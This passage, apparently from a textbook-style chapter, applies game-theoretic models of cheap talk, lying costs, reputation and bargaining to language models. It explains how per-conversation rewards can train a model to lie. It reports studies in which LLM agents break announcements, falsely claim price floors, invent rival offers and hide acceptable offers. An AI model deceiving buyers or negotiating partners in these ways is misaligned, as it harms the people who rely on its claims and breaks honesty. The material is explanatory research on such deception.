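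El and Zou also tested the models on people, showing them pairs of descriptions of 49 products, one from the original Llama model and one from a version trained with both the choices and the comments. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly its win rate with the simulated audience, so what the model had learned about persuasion also worked on people. These readers could not check the descriptions either, and the test did not compare accurate pitches with misleading ones, so it does not show how much of the advantage came from false claims.

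## Lying costs and inflated language

In most of the models so far, a false statement costs the sender no more than a true one. In practice, a liar may have to pay a fine, forge a document or feel guilty, and a developer can subtract points from a program's reward for each false claim. A *lying cost* is a loss the sender bears for sending a false message, whatever the receiver does.

The idea that costs can make a signal credible goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who asked in 1973 why employers might pay more for education that teaches nothing useful. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they think are able and 1 to everyone else. A year of study takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in pay for an able worker and 1 for a less able worker. If employers treat a year and a half of study as proof of ability, an able worker puts in 0.75 of effort to gain 1 in pay, while a less able worker would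 have to put in 1.5 for the same gain. Only able workers study, so employers are right to treat study as proof of ability. The signal is credible because sending it costs more for workers who lack the ability it signals.

In Spence's model, able workers must bear a cost to send a true signal. A lying cost applies only to false messages, but in equilibrium senders usually lie and incur it.

### Why almost everyone exaggerates

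Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added such a cost to the cheap-talk model of the shop assistant, who wants customers to buy slightly more power than they need. In his main example, the assistant's loss becomes

(*y* − *θ* − *b*)² + *k*(*m* − *θ*)²,

where *θ* is the power the customer needs, *y* is what the customer buys, *m* is what the assistant claims the customer needs, and *k* sets how costly lies are. Because the cost grows with the square of the lie, a tiny exaggeration costs almost nothing.

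Full honesty therefore fails here too, because customers expect some exaggeration and discount what they hear. An honest report would lead them to buy too little, so assistants keep exaggerating even though it fools nobody.

With a lying cost, unlike under cheap talk, the exaggeration settles where a little more of it costs as much as it gains. If the claim rises by one small unit, the customer's estimate of *θ* rises by 1/*m*′ units, where *m*′ is the rate at which claims rise with needs. At the margin, each unit of the estimate is worth 2*b* to the assistant, and each unit of the claim costs 2*k*(*m* − *θ*). Setting the two equal gives

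*m*′ = *b* / [*k*(*m* − *θ*)].

When the bias *b* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, an assistant whose customer needs 0 reports 0, because no customer needs less. The exaggeration grows with the customer's need and levels off near *b*/*k* = 0.2. A customer who needs 0.5 hears "0.69" and correctly works out that they need 0.5. If the assistant had honestly said "0.5", the customer would have concluded that they need 0.32.

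The rule breaks down at the top of the scale, since claims can't go above 1. An assistant following it would claim 1 for a customer who needs 0.80 and could claim nothing higher for customers who need more. The breakdown starts at 0.76, because an assistant whose customer needs just under 0.80 does better by claiming 1. Every customer who needs more than 0.76 therefore hears "1" and buys 0.88, the average need in that group. Kartik proves that on a bounded scale, however high the lying cost, assistants can't always be honest and customers can't always infer the true need from the claim, as long as greater needs never lead to lower claims.

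Both parties are still much better off than with cheap talk. The customer's average loss is about 0.001, compared with 0.031 from the two cheap-talk messages and 0.01 from letting the assistant decide. The assistant's average loss is about 0.025, down from 0.041, although more than half of it comes from exaggerating.

As *k* falls towards zero, the group making the top claim grows to include nearly every assistant, and any remaining information comes from how they phrase that claim, as in cheap talk. If *k* is very large, claims are close to the truth. Lying costs also allow communication between parties whose interests are too far apart for cheap talk. In Kartik's example, claims remain informative up to a bias of *k* + 0.25, compared with 0.25 for a single cheap-talk message.

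### When there is no highest claim

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, used a scale with no upper limit, as would suit a share price forecast. Senders can then always make a higher claim. They inflate every claim, except possibly the one for the lowest state, and rational receivers infer the truth exactly. With the squared cost used above, the exaggeration again approaches *b*/*k*.

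Naive receivers can have the same effect as a lying cost. Suppose the sender addresses a whole market and cares about its average response, and a share *q* of the market takes claims literally. A sender with bias *b* then exaggerates by *b*/*q*. With a bias of 0.1 and 20% naive receivers, the exaggeration is 0.5. The other 80% subtract 0.5 and act correctly, while the naive receivers overshoot by 0.5. The average response is therefore 0.1 too high, which is what the sender wants. If only 10% were naive, the sender would exaggerate by 1 and harm each of them more.

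The formula is the same when there is only one receiver, who is naive with probability *q*, but the sender no longer gets what it wants. A naive receiver overshoots the sender's ideal by 0.4, and the sender's average loss is 0.04. The risk of overshooting limits how much the sender exaggerates. A laptop seller who wants the sale regardless of the harm to the buyer runs no such risk, so buyers who believed it only encouraged it to lie.

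Kartik and colleagues draw a lesson for banks whose analysts recommend shares the bank has a stake in. If all investors were rational, the bias would only destroy information, and a bank would have its own reasons to keep its analysts independent. When some investors are naive, the bank can get the average response it wants, so a regulator may have to require that independence.

Kartik and colleagues also name inflated grades and reference letters as applications, but do not test them. Grades have a top mark, so the version of the model with a ceiling fits them better. It predicts that weaker students get inflated marks that still distinguish them from one another, while good and excellent students all get the top mark. Letters leave more room for exaggeration, and the theory predicts that an honest letter hurts the candidate. Crowding at the top mark is a common complaint but weak evidence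 for lying costs, because teachers who felt no such cost and wanted high marks for everyone could also produce it. It would be stronger evidence if the crowding shrank when inflating a grade became more costly.

The evidence on financial analysts is somewhat closer to the theory. Studies that Kartik and colleagues cite found that analysts with conflicts of interest made overoptimistic recommendations and that investors differed systematically in how they responded to the same recommendation, as one would expect in a market with both naive and rational investors.

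### The laptop seller with a cost for lying

Suppose now that every false statement costs the laptop seller *c*, where *c* is between 0 and 1. A sale is still worth 1, and the buyer knows the seller's policy.

The seller can't be honest all the time in equilibrium. Buyers would then accept every "sound", and a lie about a faulty laptop would earn 1 − *c*, which is more than the zero it gets for the truth. It can't lie every time either, because buyers would refuse and each lie would lose *c*. So the seller of a faulty laptop must sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth, which it will do only if the two earn the same. The truth earns 0. If buyers accept "sound" with probability *a*, a lie earns *a* − *c*. Therefore

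*a* = *c*.

Buyers accept some claims and refuse others, so they must also be indifferent between accepting and refusing. This requires that a laptop called "sound" have, in their view, exactly a one-half chance of being sound. As with the seller's test, that happens when the seller calls 3/7 (about 43%) of the faulty laptops "sound".

Raising the lying cost makes buyers more trusting but doesn't change how often the seller lies. False claims cover 30% of the laptops, and a fraction *c* of those claims end in a sale, where *c* is the lying cost. Raising the cost from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore raises sales of faulty laptops from 6% of the stock to 24%. Buyers break even because sales of sound laptops rise by the same amount. The seller earns 0.3*c* on average, so it gains from a higher penalty on its own lies.

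Lying stops being worthwhile only when *c* reaches 1, the value of a sale. Above that, the seller is honest, buyers believe the seller, and each side earns 0.3 on average.

Below that point, the result is different if the buyer is frozen and believes every claim. The seller always earns 1 − *c* by lying to this buyer, so it lies about every faulty laptop as long as *c* is below 1.

| Cost of a lie | Faulty laptops called "sound": believing buyer | Faulty laptops called "sound": Bayesian buyer | Faulty laptops sold, as a share of stock: believing buyer | Faulty laptops sold, as a share of stock: Bayesian buyer |
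|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 43% | 70% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 43% | 70% | 24% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Honesty penalties in a training reward

A developer who subtracts *c* from the reward for each false claim is choosing this cost. If the developer raises the penalty from 0.2 to 0.8 and measures how often the seller lies, nothing changes with either kind of buyer. It would be easy to conclude that penalties don't work, when the penalty is only a little too small. (If a checker catches only some of the lies, the fine has to be larger still.)

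The change is abrupt because every sale is worth the same. If sales to a believing buyer instead vary in value from 0 to 2, a penalty of 1 stops lies only in sales worth less than 1. The rate of lying then falls gradually as the penalty rises, but the remaining lies are in the most valuable sales.

The shop assistant also responds gradually, because it can choose how big a lie to tell. Against frozen customers who believe it, the best exaggeration is *b*/(1 + *k*), or about 0.067 with the earlier numbers, down from 0.1 without a penalty. Against customers who adapt, it exaggerates by nearly 0.2 over most of the scale. Yet most of the customers who adapt buy exactly what they need, while the frozen customers buy too much. Measuring only the distance between claims and the truth would make the assistant with adapting customers look like the worse liar.

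A sender can lose more under a weak penalty than under a strong one. When there is no highest claim and receivers adapt, the exaggeration approaches *b*/*k*, so the sender loses *k*(*b*/*k*)² = *b*²/*k* per message. Dividing the penalty rate *k* by ten multiplies that loss by ten. Bertomeu and Cheynel find the same pattern in their model. As the lying cost shrinks towards zero, messages become fully informative, but the bias and the sender's losses grow without limit. They point out that such a sender would probably refuse to communicate if it could.

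A penalty on false statements does not apply to silence, so a sender can avoid it by refusing to communicate. In an extension of his model, Kartik shows that this option need not change the outcome, because receivers can treat silence as the worst possible news, and senders then gain nothing from it. A frozen partner may not treat silence this way. If 60% of laptops were sound and a buyer kept to that estimate when the seller said nothing, a seller facing a penalty above 1 could keep quiet about every fault and sell the whole stock. The penalty would also not apply to a truthful claim that a laptop "passed our test", however weak the test.

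### How much people dislike lying

Augustine held that every lie is a sin, while economists usually model people as selfish and indifferent to other people's welfare. Gneezy's *Deception* describes these two extremes and then tests how people behave. In his account, people consider how much more they would gain by lying than by telling the truth, and they also care how much the lie would harm the other person. He found that people lie more often when they have more to gain.

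In other experiments, no other participant loses from a lie. In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) had people draw a number at random and report any number they liked, and paid them based only on the report. Most people who lied reported the highest number, but some lied by less than they could have. These partial lies were more common when the experimenter couldn't see the true number, and when the highest number was less likely to come up.

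Those two findings suggest that people also want to look honest, since a claim to the top prize is most suspicious when the top prize is rare. Kartik's model leaves this motive out because its lying cost depends on the literal meaning of the message, not on what the listener concludes from it.

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues conclude from these data and their own new experiments that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

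The same reluctance to lie persisted when the payoffs were 500 times larger. A fixed lying cost cannot explain that, because a large enough payoff would exceed it. The cost may grow with the payoff, or some people may refuse to lie for any payoff these experiments can offer. Gneezy's participants did respond to incentives, but they were lying to another player who stood to lose, so the two kinds of experiment may not measure the same reluctance.

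An average also hides differences between people that matter to the laptop buyer. If 60% of sellers never lie and the rest have no scruples, buyers who can't tell them apart accept every claim, because the share of liars is below 3/7. The unscrupulous sellers can then lie every time and still sell everything. Their lies are profitable because most sellers are honest, at least until buyers can learn from past dealings which sellers to avoid.

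### Do language models behave as if lying were costly?

A model with a fixed lying cost would lie only when the gain exceeded that cost. A model that had learned honesty as a habit might tell the truth however high the stakes, or might lie whenever the wording of a request did not trigger the habit.

In Taylor and Bergen's Matching Pennies game, adding a reminder that lying is wrong reduced deception much more in some models than in others. The reminder may have acted as a lying cost that the models weighed differently, or the models may simply have differed in how well they followed instructions. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it varied the reminder but not the gain from lying. The reminder was also part of the prompt rather than of training.

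An honesty penalty also differs from a person's conscience because it applies only during training, whereas a person who hates lying feels that aversion at each lie. After training, the program keeps whatever policy the penalty produced. If its training sales were all worth less than the penalty, it may have learned never to lie, or to lie only when a sale is worth more than the penalty. Both policies would have earned the same reward in training, and they would differ only when a sale exceeded the penalty.

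## Reputation, repeated dealings and rewards that end with the conversation

A seller that has no scruples and faces no fine for lying may still tell the truth if a lie would reduce its later sales. It does so to protect its reputation, meaning what buyers believe about it based on its past behaviour.

### When future sales keep a seller honest

Suppose the seller offers the same buyer one laptop after another, each sound with probability 0.3. The buyer believes every claim until a laptop sold as "sound" turns out to be faulty, then never buys again. Let *δ* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the seller gives the next sale relative to the present one. *δ* may be low because the seller is impatient or because there is a good chance that there will be no next sale.

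An honest seller earns 0.3 per laptop on average, so its future is worth

0.3*δ* + 0.3*δ*² + 0.3*δ*³ + … = 0.3*δ* / (1 − *δ*).

When the seller has a faulty laptop, a lie earns 1 now and nothing afterwards. The truth earns nothing now but keeps the future. Honesty is therefore the better policy if 0.3*δ* / (1 − *δ*) is at least 1, which means

*δ* ≥ 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

If *δ* is simply the chance of another sale, the seller must expect at least three and a third more sales, because each is worth only 0.3 to an honest seller.

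The buyer's threat is credible because a buyer who expects only lies is right to refuse, and a seller whom nobody believes gains nothing from honesty. Patient players can therefore sustain honesty, but they could also babble from the first sale, since babbling in every sale remains an equilibrium however high *δ* is.

A reward computed on one conversation sets *δ* to zero. Reinforcement learning programs often have their own discount factor, which weights later rewards within an *episode*, the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. If the episode ends with the conversation, that factor doesn't apply to rewards from later customers. Against a buyer who starts out trusting, the program's best policy is to call every laptop "sound", as in the first section.

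### What else the result needs

Repeated dealings deter lying only if lies can be discovered. If the buyer discovers a lie only with probability *q*, the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 1 / (1 + 0.3*q*).

| Chance that a lie comes to light | Smallest *δ* that keeps the seller honest |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.97 |

The seller may also choose lies that the buyer is less likely to discover. When *δ* is 0.8, staying honest is worth 1.2 in future payoffs. Losing that much is enough to deter a lie that the buyer is sure to discover, but a lie with an even chance of discovery has an expected loss of only 0.6, which is not enough. A seller who is honest about broken screens may therefore still lie about worn batteries, which are harder to notice.

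*Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) models a hostile sender whose messages could plausibly have come from a good sender in a different state of the world. Receivers who start with different views can go on disagreeing even after infinitely many messages. Letting them check facts doesn't limit this tactic, but a sender's concern for its reputation can.

The seller also has to keep the same identity. If it can reopen under a new name and buyers trust newcomers, it loses nothing by being found out. Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but then honest newcomers can't sell either.

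Finally, there must be no known last sale, at least if buyers are certain that the seller cares only about sales. In the last sale, the seller has no future sales to protect, so buyers ignore what it says. Nothing it does in the second-to-last sale can change that, so it has no reason to be honest then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier sale.

### The liar who waits

Buyers are rarely certain of a seller's motives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a receiver who can judge a sender's motives only by the sender's conduct. A sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even a hostile sender has a reason to tell the truth for a while. In some situations, the hostile sender then benefits from using that reputation to deceive the receiver.

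Suppose 60% of laptop sellers are always honest, and the other 40% are opportunists who care only about sales. Everyone knows that each seller will offer a buyer ten laptops, and all ten sales count equally. Buyers reasonably believe each claim until they catch a lie, because they would stop buying only if the share of opportunists reached 3/7, or about 43%.

An opportunist with a clean record can sell the tenth laptop whatever its condition, so reaching that sale with a clean record is worth 1. Each earlier sale is worth another 0.3 to a seller who stays honest. If the eighth laptop is faulty, lying earns 1, while telling the truth preserves 1.3 from the last two sales. If the ninth is faulty, lying and telling the truth are both worth 1. No strategy therefore earns the opportunist more than being honest nine times and then calling the tenth laptop "sound" whatever its condition. Its record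 after nine sales is the same as an honest seller's, so the buyer can't use it to tell which kind of seller this is.

An unusually valuable sale can make an opportunist lie earlier. With twenty sales, an opportunist who stays honest in the fifth keeps a future worth 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2. If the fifth laptop is faulty and selling it is worth more than 5.2, the opportunist lies in that sale.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested a game of this kind in the laboratory. The game lasted twenty periods, and one of them, the key period, counted more than the others. Receivers faced either a human sender who wanted them to decide wrongly or a computer that always told the truth, and after each period they learned whether the sender had lied. The human senders often used the waiting tactic, telling the truth until the key period and then lying. The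 results did not fit the standard equilibrium prediction. In the published version, the key period is the fifth, and the variants differ in how much it counts and how many senders are truthful.

The parties can make cashing in less attractive by letting the stakes grow. In the model in *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), stakes rise over the relationship when the potential conflict of interest is large. In the open-ended laptop example, raising the stakes by 10% with each sale has the same effect as multiplying *δ* by 1.1. A seller with a *δ* of 0.7, who would otherwise lie, then just meets the condition for honesty.

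### The honest adviser who distorts

Concern for reputation can also lead an adviser to make false statements even when their interests match the decision maker's. The economist Stephen Morris modelled this in 2001 with an adviser who privately sees imperfect evidence and may be good, meaning they want what the decision maker wants, or biased, meaning they always push the decision in one particular direction.

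Suppose a laptop buyer consults an adviser whose inspections are right 90% of the time. Half of all advisers are biased and call every laptop "sound", while the other half report what they find. The table gives the probability the buyer should assign to the adviser's honesty once the laptop's true condition is known.

| Adviser's report | Laptop turns out sound | Laptop turns out faulty |
|---|---|---|
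| "Sound" | 47% | 9% |
| "Faulty" | 100% | 100% |

Even a correct report of "sound" lowers the adviser's standing from 50% to 47%, because biased advisers give that report more often. A mistaken report of "faulty" raises it to 100%, because no biased adviser would make that mistake. An honest adviser who wants the buyer to listen next time therefore has a reason to call a good laptop "faulty".

If future advice matters enough, every honest adviser does this. Biased advisers then have to say "faulty" too, since "sound" would reveal their bias. Everyone says the same thing, so the buyer learns nothing from the advisers, even though half of them wanted to help. Raising *δ* makes this adviser less honest, although it made the laptop seller honest.

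### How much a reputation can earn

If buyers know that the seller cares only about sales, repeated dealings can't earn it more than honesty does, however patient it is. Buyers buy only if, after the seller's message, the laptop has at least a 50% chance of being sound. To keep its message that credible, the seller must sometimes give up the sale of a faulty laptop, and it will do so only if that is worth at least as much to it as lying. Its payoff therefore can't exceed what it would get by giving up all such sales, which is 0.3 per laptop.

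A seller who can commit to a rule earns 0.6 by passing 3/7 of the faulty laptops. Reputation can't simply enforce that rule, because buyers see individual results and not the probabilities behind them. When a laptop that passed turns out to be faulty, they can't tell whether the seller followed the rule or passed more faulty laptops than it allows.

Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, found that uncertainty about how much the seller minds lying can close the gap. His buyers have the same payoffs as the laptop buyer. They arrive one at a time and see the condition of every past laptop and what the seller said about it. The seller bears a cost for each lie, but only the seller knows how large it is. Every cost that buyers consider possible is below 1, the value of a sale, so a seller with any of these costs would lie to a buyer who believed the lie.

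For a very patient seller with no lying cost, Pei's formula gives a highest possible payoff per laptop of

0.3 × [1 + *c* / (0.6 + 0.4*c*)],

where *c* is the highest lying cost that buyers consider possible. When *c* is 0.5 this is about 0.49, and as *c* approaches 1 it approaches 0.6, the commitment payoff. A seller whose own cost is the highest possible gets no more than 0.3.

The seller without scruples profits because buyers may mistake it for one with strong scruples. In the equilibrium Pei constructs, sellers of every kind sometimes lie while buyers are still learning about them, though the most scrupulous lie least. One exposed lie therefore damages a seller's reputation but doesn't destroy it, and the seller can rebuild it with a run of honest reports before lying again.

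In these best equilibria, sellers approach the commitment payoff by being honest in some periods and dishonest in others, rather than lying at a steady rate by applying a rule like the 3/7 test to every laptop. A seller willing to choose at random every time would be equally willing to tell the truth every time, and that earns at most 0.3.

Dishonest sellers can do worse when buyers think there might be a seller who would rather lose a sale than lie. Sellers with moderate scruples can then do well by imitating that honest seller, so they lie less often. This leaves unscrupulous sellers less cover for their own lies.

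In Pei's result, reputation benefits sellers but not buyers. When a seller earns 0.6 per laptop, its buyers gain nothing on average, just as under the 3/7 test. Reputation can support a good deal of lying as well as honesty, even when every lie is discovered.

### One model, millions of conversations

A deployed language model seems to have an unusually strong reason to protect its reputation. A lie by one copy is evidence about every other copy running on the same weights and instructions, whereas a human salesman's lie is mostly evidence about him alone. The same model may be holding millions of conversations, and customers who compare notes could quickly discover that it lies.

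But the loss falls on the company, and it affects the model only if training includes it. Suppose a model sells laptops in 1,000 conversations a day and makes 300 sales when it is honest and buyers believe it. If each exposed lie makes 0.5% of the next day's buyers stop believing the model, each exposed lie gains one sale today and loses 1.5 tomorrow, so the company would be better off without it.

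A developer who scores each conversation separately would still train the model to lie. A lie reduces sales in the next day's conversations, but that loss doesn't lower the score of the conversation containing the lie, and it occurs whatever the model says the next day. When a laptop is faulty, calling it "sound" earns a sale if the buyer believes it, and calling it "faulty" earns nothing. Training therefore keeps making "sound" more likely even as trust declines. Once no buyer believes the model, neither word earns anything, so training stops reinforcing the lie but doesn't push the model back towards honesty.

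This problem arises even if customers remember perfectly and punish every lie, because the training signal doesn't include punishment that comes in another conversation.

Longer conversations help only in part. If one conversation contains ten sales and the reward is their total, a lie exposed early can lose the model later sales. But against a buyer who leaves after the first exposed lie, a policy of nine honest sales followed by a dishonest one still earns as much as any other, just as it did for the opportunist. Lies that surface only after the conversation ends never reduce the reward. Training on whole conversations could therefore teach a model to be accurate about what the customer can check immediately and inaccurate about the rest.

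A company can also break the link between conduct and reputation by replacing a model without changing its name, or by selling the same model under a new name. But a model whose instructions include a record of past dealings may take its reputation into account even though training never rewarded it for doing so. Experiments with repeated games test this.

### Do language models lie less when games repeat?

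In *When Agents Lie*, groups of five agents played six games of ten rounds each. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its action. It then saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, and rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The researchers included those ratings in its prompt for the next round.

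In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the private plan already described the deviation in more than 90% of cases. But when GPT agents played a game in which somebody had to volunteer to spare the group a loss, the plan did so for only 4.5% of their broken announcements. The models also wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not reflect how the models reached their choices.

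Three models and six games gave 18 groups of identical agents. On average across these groups, agents broke 70% of their announcements in the first round, 50% in the second and 44% in the tenth. Between the first and last rounds, the rate fell by more than ten percentage points in ten groups, stayed roughly level in seven and rose in one. Lying therefore declined overall with repetition, but the payoffs show that the decline meant different things in different games.

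| Game and model | Announcements broken in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 | Average payoff in round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dinner bill, GPT | 90% | 97% | 92% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Shared dinner bill, Claude | 100% | 6% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Shared fund, GPT | 97% | 62% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Shared fund, Claude | 100% | 17% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| Shared fund, Llama | 89% | 87% | 90% | 5.99 | 5.21 |
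| Volunteering, GPT | 10% | 19% | 33% | −0.12 | −1.53 |

In the shared-fund game, players divide five tokens between themselves and a fund that multiplies contributions by 1.5 and splits them equally. Each player earns 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everybody contributes everything. GPT agents became almost perfectly honest in this game, but mainly by announcing that they would contribute nothing and then contributing nothing. Claude agents at the dinner likewise stopped promising to order the cheap dish and kept ordering the expensive one. Of the groups in the table, only the Claude agents in the shared-fund game came close to the pattern expected if reputation helps everyone. Their average trust rating rose from 1.00 to 4.19 as their announcements became more accurate and their payoffs increased. Some groups in other games followed a similar course, including Claude agents fishing a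 shared lake, who broke 95% of their announcements in the first round and 41% in the last while their average payoff rose from 0 to 1.34.

The experiment is a weak test of the *δ* condition. The prompts told agents about earlier rounds but didn't say how many would follow, and the rules described each game as if it were played once. The agents may have become more honest because false announcements had stopped working, without giving any weight to future rounds. A version in which the same models played ten rounds without memory or ratings would help separate these explanations.

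*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* uses the same six games in a single round, but it can't serve as that comparison because the researchers assigned the models' announcements and none of its nine models played in the repeated games. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. They took 73% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, and 38% of the opportunities to gain at the group's expense. For most broken promises, most models' reasoning showed little sign that they had noticed breaking one. This may not conflict with the planned deviations in the repeated games, since a model that didn't choose its promise has less reason to mention it.

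Messages can also change repeated play without any reputation for honesty. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small models play four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each choice. Messages reduced the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, and average payoffs rose in every game. But the study did not measure whether the messages were true. In one model, Qwen, irrelevant text also made switching less likely, with a bit more than half the effect of a message from the partner. Some of the apparent benefit of communication may therefore come from extra text in the prompt, whatever it says.

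Reputation also depends on partners acting on what they have seen, and some models did this poorly. *When Agents Lie* placed one Llama agent at a dinner with four GPT agents. The Llama agent's payoff averaged 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements, yet the gap persisted through all ten rounds. The Llama agent could have ordered the expensive dish every round to avoid being exploited, much as a deceived laptop buyer can refuse to buy.

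With four Claude agents, the Llama agent did even worse, averaging 0.02 against their 2.62. The paper attributes both gaps to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the others treated them as cheap talk. This explanation is less convincing for the Claude agents, which broke only 14% of their announcements here. For much of the game, the Llama agent seems to have ordered the cheap dish when its partners had announced the expensive one.

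A payoff gap doesn't prove exploitation. The conference abstract of *When Agents Lie* mentions gaps of up to 5.00 points, but the full results include one of 8.51, in a game about a bar that is enjoyable only when fewer than half the group goes. A single Claude agent averaged 8.55 while four Llama agents averaged 0.04. Llama agents earned about the same when they played among themselves, because they mostly stayed at home, so Claude's success took almost nothing from them.

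## Negotiation when each side hides its limit

So far the laptop has had a fixed price, and only the seller has had something to hide. When the price is negotiable, the buyer does too. Suppose both know the laptop is sound. The seller would accept any price down to $300, and the buyer would pay up to $500. These limits are their *reservation prices*, and the $200 between them is the gain a sale would create. At a price of $300 the buyer gets all of it, and at $500 the seller does.

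Neither party knows the other's limit, so each can gain by misstating its own. If the seller believes the buyer can't pay more than $350, it will settle for that or less, and the buyer keeps at least $150. A seller who convincingly claims to need $450 gains just as much. But if both stick to these claims, they can't agree on a price and lose the whole $200.

### How far to shade an offer

In 1983, the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how far each side should depart from its true limit when it can only name a price. In their *double auction*, the seller writes down an ask and the buyer writes down a bid at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade halfway between the two; otherwise, they don't trade.

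Let the seller's limit *c* and the buyer's limit *v* each be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of each other. In the best-known equilibrium,

- the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4
- the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12

To see where the buyer's formula comes from, note that the seller's asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises a bid *b* slightly, it wins a few more trades, each worth *v* − *b*. It also pays half of the increase in every trade it would have made anyway, which means all those with asks between 1/4 and *b*. The gain and the loss balance when

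*v* − *b* = ½ × (*b* − 1/4),

and solving for *b* gives 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The seller's formula follows from the same reasoning in reverse.

A seller with a limit of 0.3 therefore asks 0.45. A buyer with a limit of 0.6 bids 0.48, and they trade at about 0.47. A buyer with a limit of 0.5 bids only 0.42 and doesn't get the laptop, although both would have gained from trading at 0.4.

The parties trade only when the bid is at least as high as the ask, which requires *v* to exceed *c* by at least 1/4. This happens in 28% of pairs, while a trade would benefit both parties in 50%. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the parties still realise 27/32 (84%) of the possible gains.

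Both would do better if both named their true limits, but each then has a reason to stop:

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids its true limit | Asks its true limit | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Bids two thirds of its limit | Asks its true limit | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| Equilibrium bid | Equilibrium ask | 0.070 | 0.070 |

A buyer's best response to an honest seller, one that always asks its true limit, is to bid two thirds of the buyer's own limit. A buyer trained with an outcome reward against such a seller, with the seller's policy frozen, would learn to bid this way.

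### An offer is not a claim

Negotiators call this *shading* an offer. It is strategic but involves no false statement. A buyer with a limit of 0.6 who bids 0.48 says only that it will pay 0.48, which is true. Anyone who knows the equilibrium can work out the limit by subtracting 1/12 from the bid and multiplying the result by 1.5, so the bid isn't deceptive by Sobel's definition. Shading loses trades even though it fools no one, because offers are binding.

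Unlike shading, the buyer's claim "I can't go above 0.48" is a lie. Making the claim doesn't directly change either side's payoff, and it works only if the seller believes it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives an example of both moves. Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread and could accept as little as $1.32. It shaded by opening at $3.20, and later falsely said that it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer's limit was $2.64, and they agreed on $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the total gain.

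Negotiators can also lie about rival offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some language models, especially OpenAI's o4-mini, invented an alternative deal to strengthen their position. Negotiators can lie about their preferences too, which matters when the deal covers more than price.

A developer can rule out false claims, such as an invented rival buyer, by restricting the messages agents can send, though the agents can still bargain hard. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) let two copies of an older Google model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, send only offers, acceptances, rejections and notices that they were leaving. In one negotiation, the seller's limit was $1,000 and the buyer offered $1,050. The seller wrote in its private notes that the offer was acceptable, but it asked for $1,200 to try to get more.

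### Why no scheme saves every worthwhile trade

It is natural to blame the auction for the missing 16% and look for a better one. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that none would save every worthwhile trade. Their theorem assumes that each side privately knows its own limit, that the two limits are independent, and that each can take any value in a continuous range. The ranges must overlap, so that a trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Under these conditions, no scheme can do all of the following when both parties act in their own interest:

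- make every trade in which the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's, and no others
- be voluntary, so that nobody who knows their own limit expects to lose by taking part
- finance itself, without money from outside

In the uniform case, suppose a broker asks both parties for their limits and arranges a trade whenever *v* is higher than *c*. The broker charges the buyer *c* and pays the seller *v*. Neither party's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. But the broker loses *v* − *c* on every trade, an average of 1/6 per pair.

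Entry fees can't cover the loss. A buyer with a limit of 0 never gains from a trade and would refuse to pay any fee, as would a seller with a limit of 1, and the broker can't tell who they are. Any other scheme that makes all the right trades and makes honesty each party's best strategy must give each party the same average gain, apart from a fixed fee, so it runs the same loss. Allowing lies doesn't help, because any outcome reached with lying can also be reached by a scheme in which honesty is the best strategy. For uniform limits, a voluntary, self-financing scheme can achieve at most 84% of the possible gains from trade, and the double auction already achieves this.

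The theorem assumes that the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap. In the tests by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, they didn't. A bag of rice was always worth less than $2.10 to the seller and more than $2.10 to the buyer, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have produced a sale every time. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect failed deals in those tests, and untrained models agreed at least 97.5% of the time.

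Farrell and Rabin cite a 1995 experiment in which people who could talk while bargaining realised more gains than the theorem allows, even though it applied to their situation. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would earn them more. But rules that reward honesty don't always produce it. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes people who kept shading their bids when bidding honestly was the best strategy whatever the other side did.

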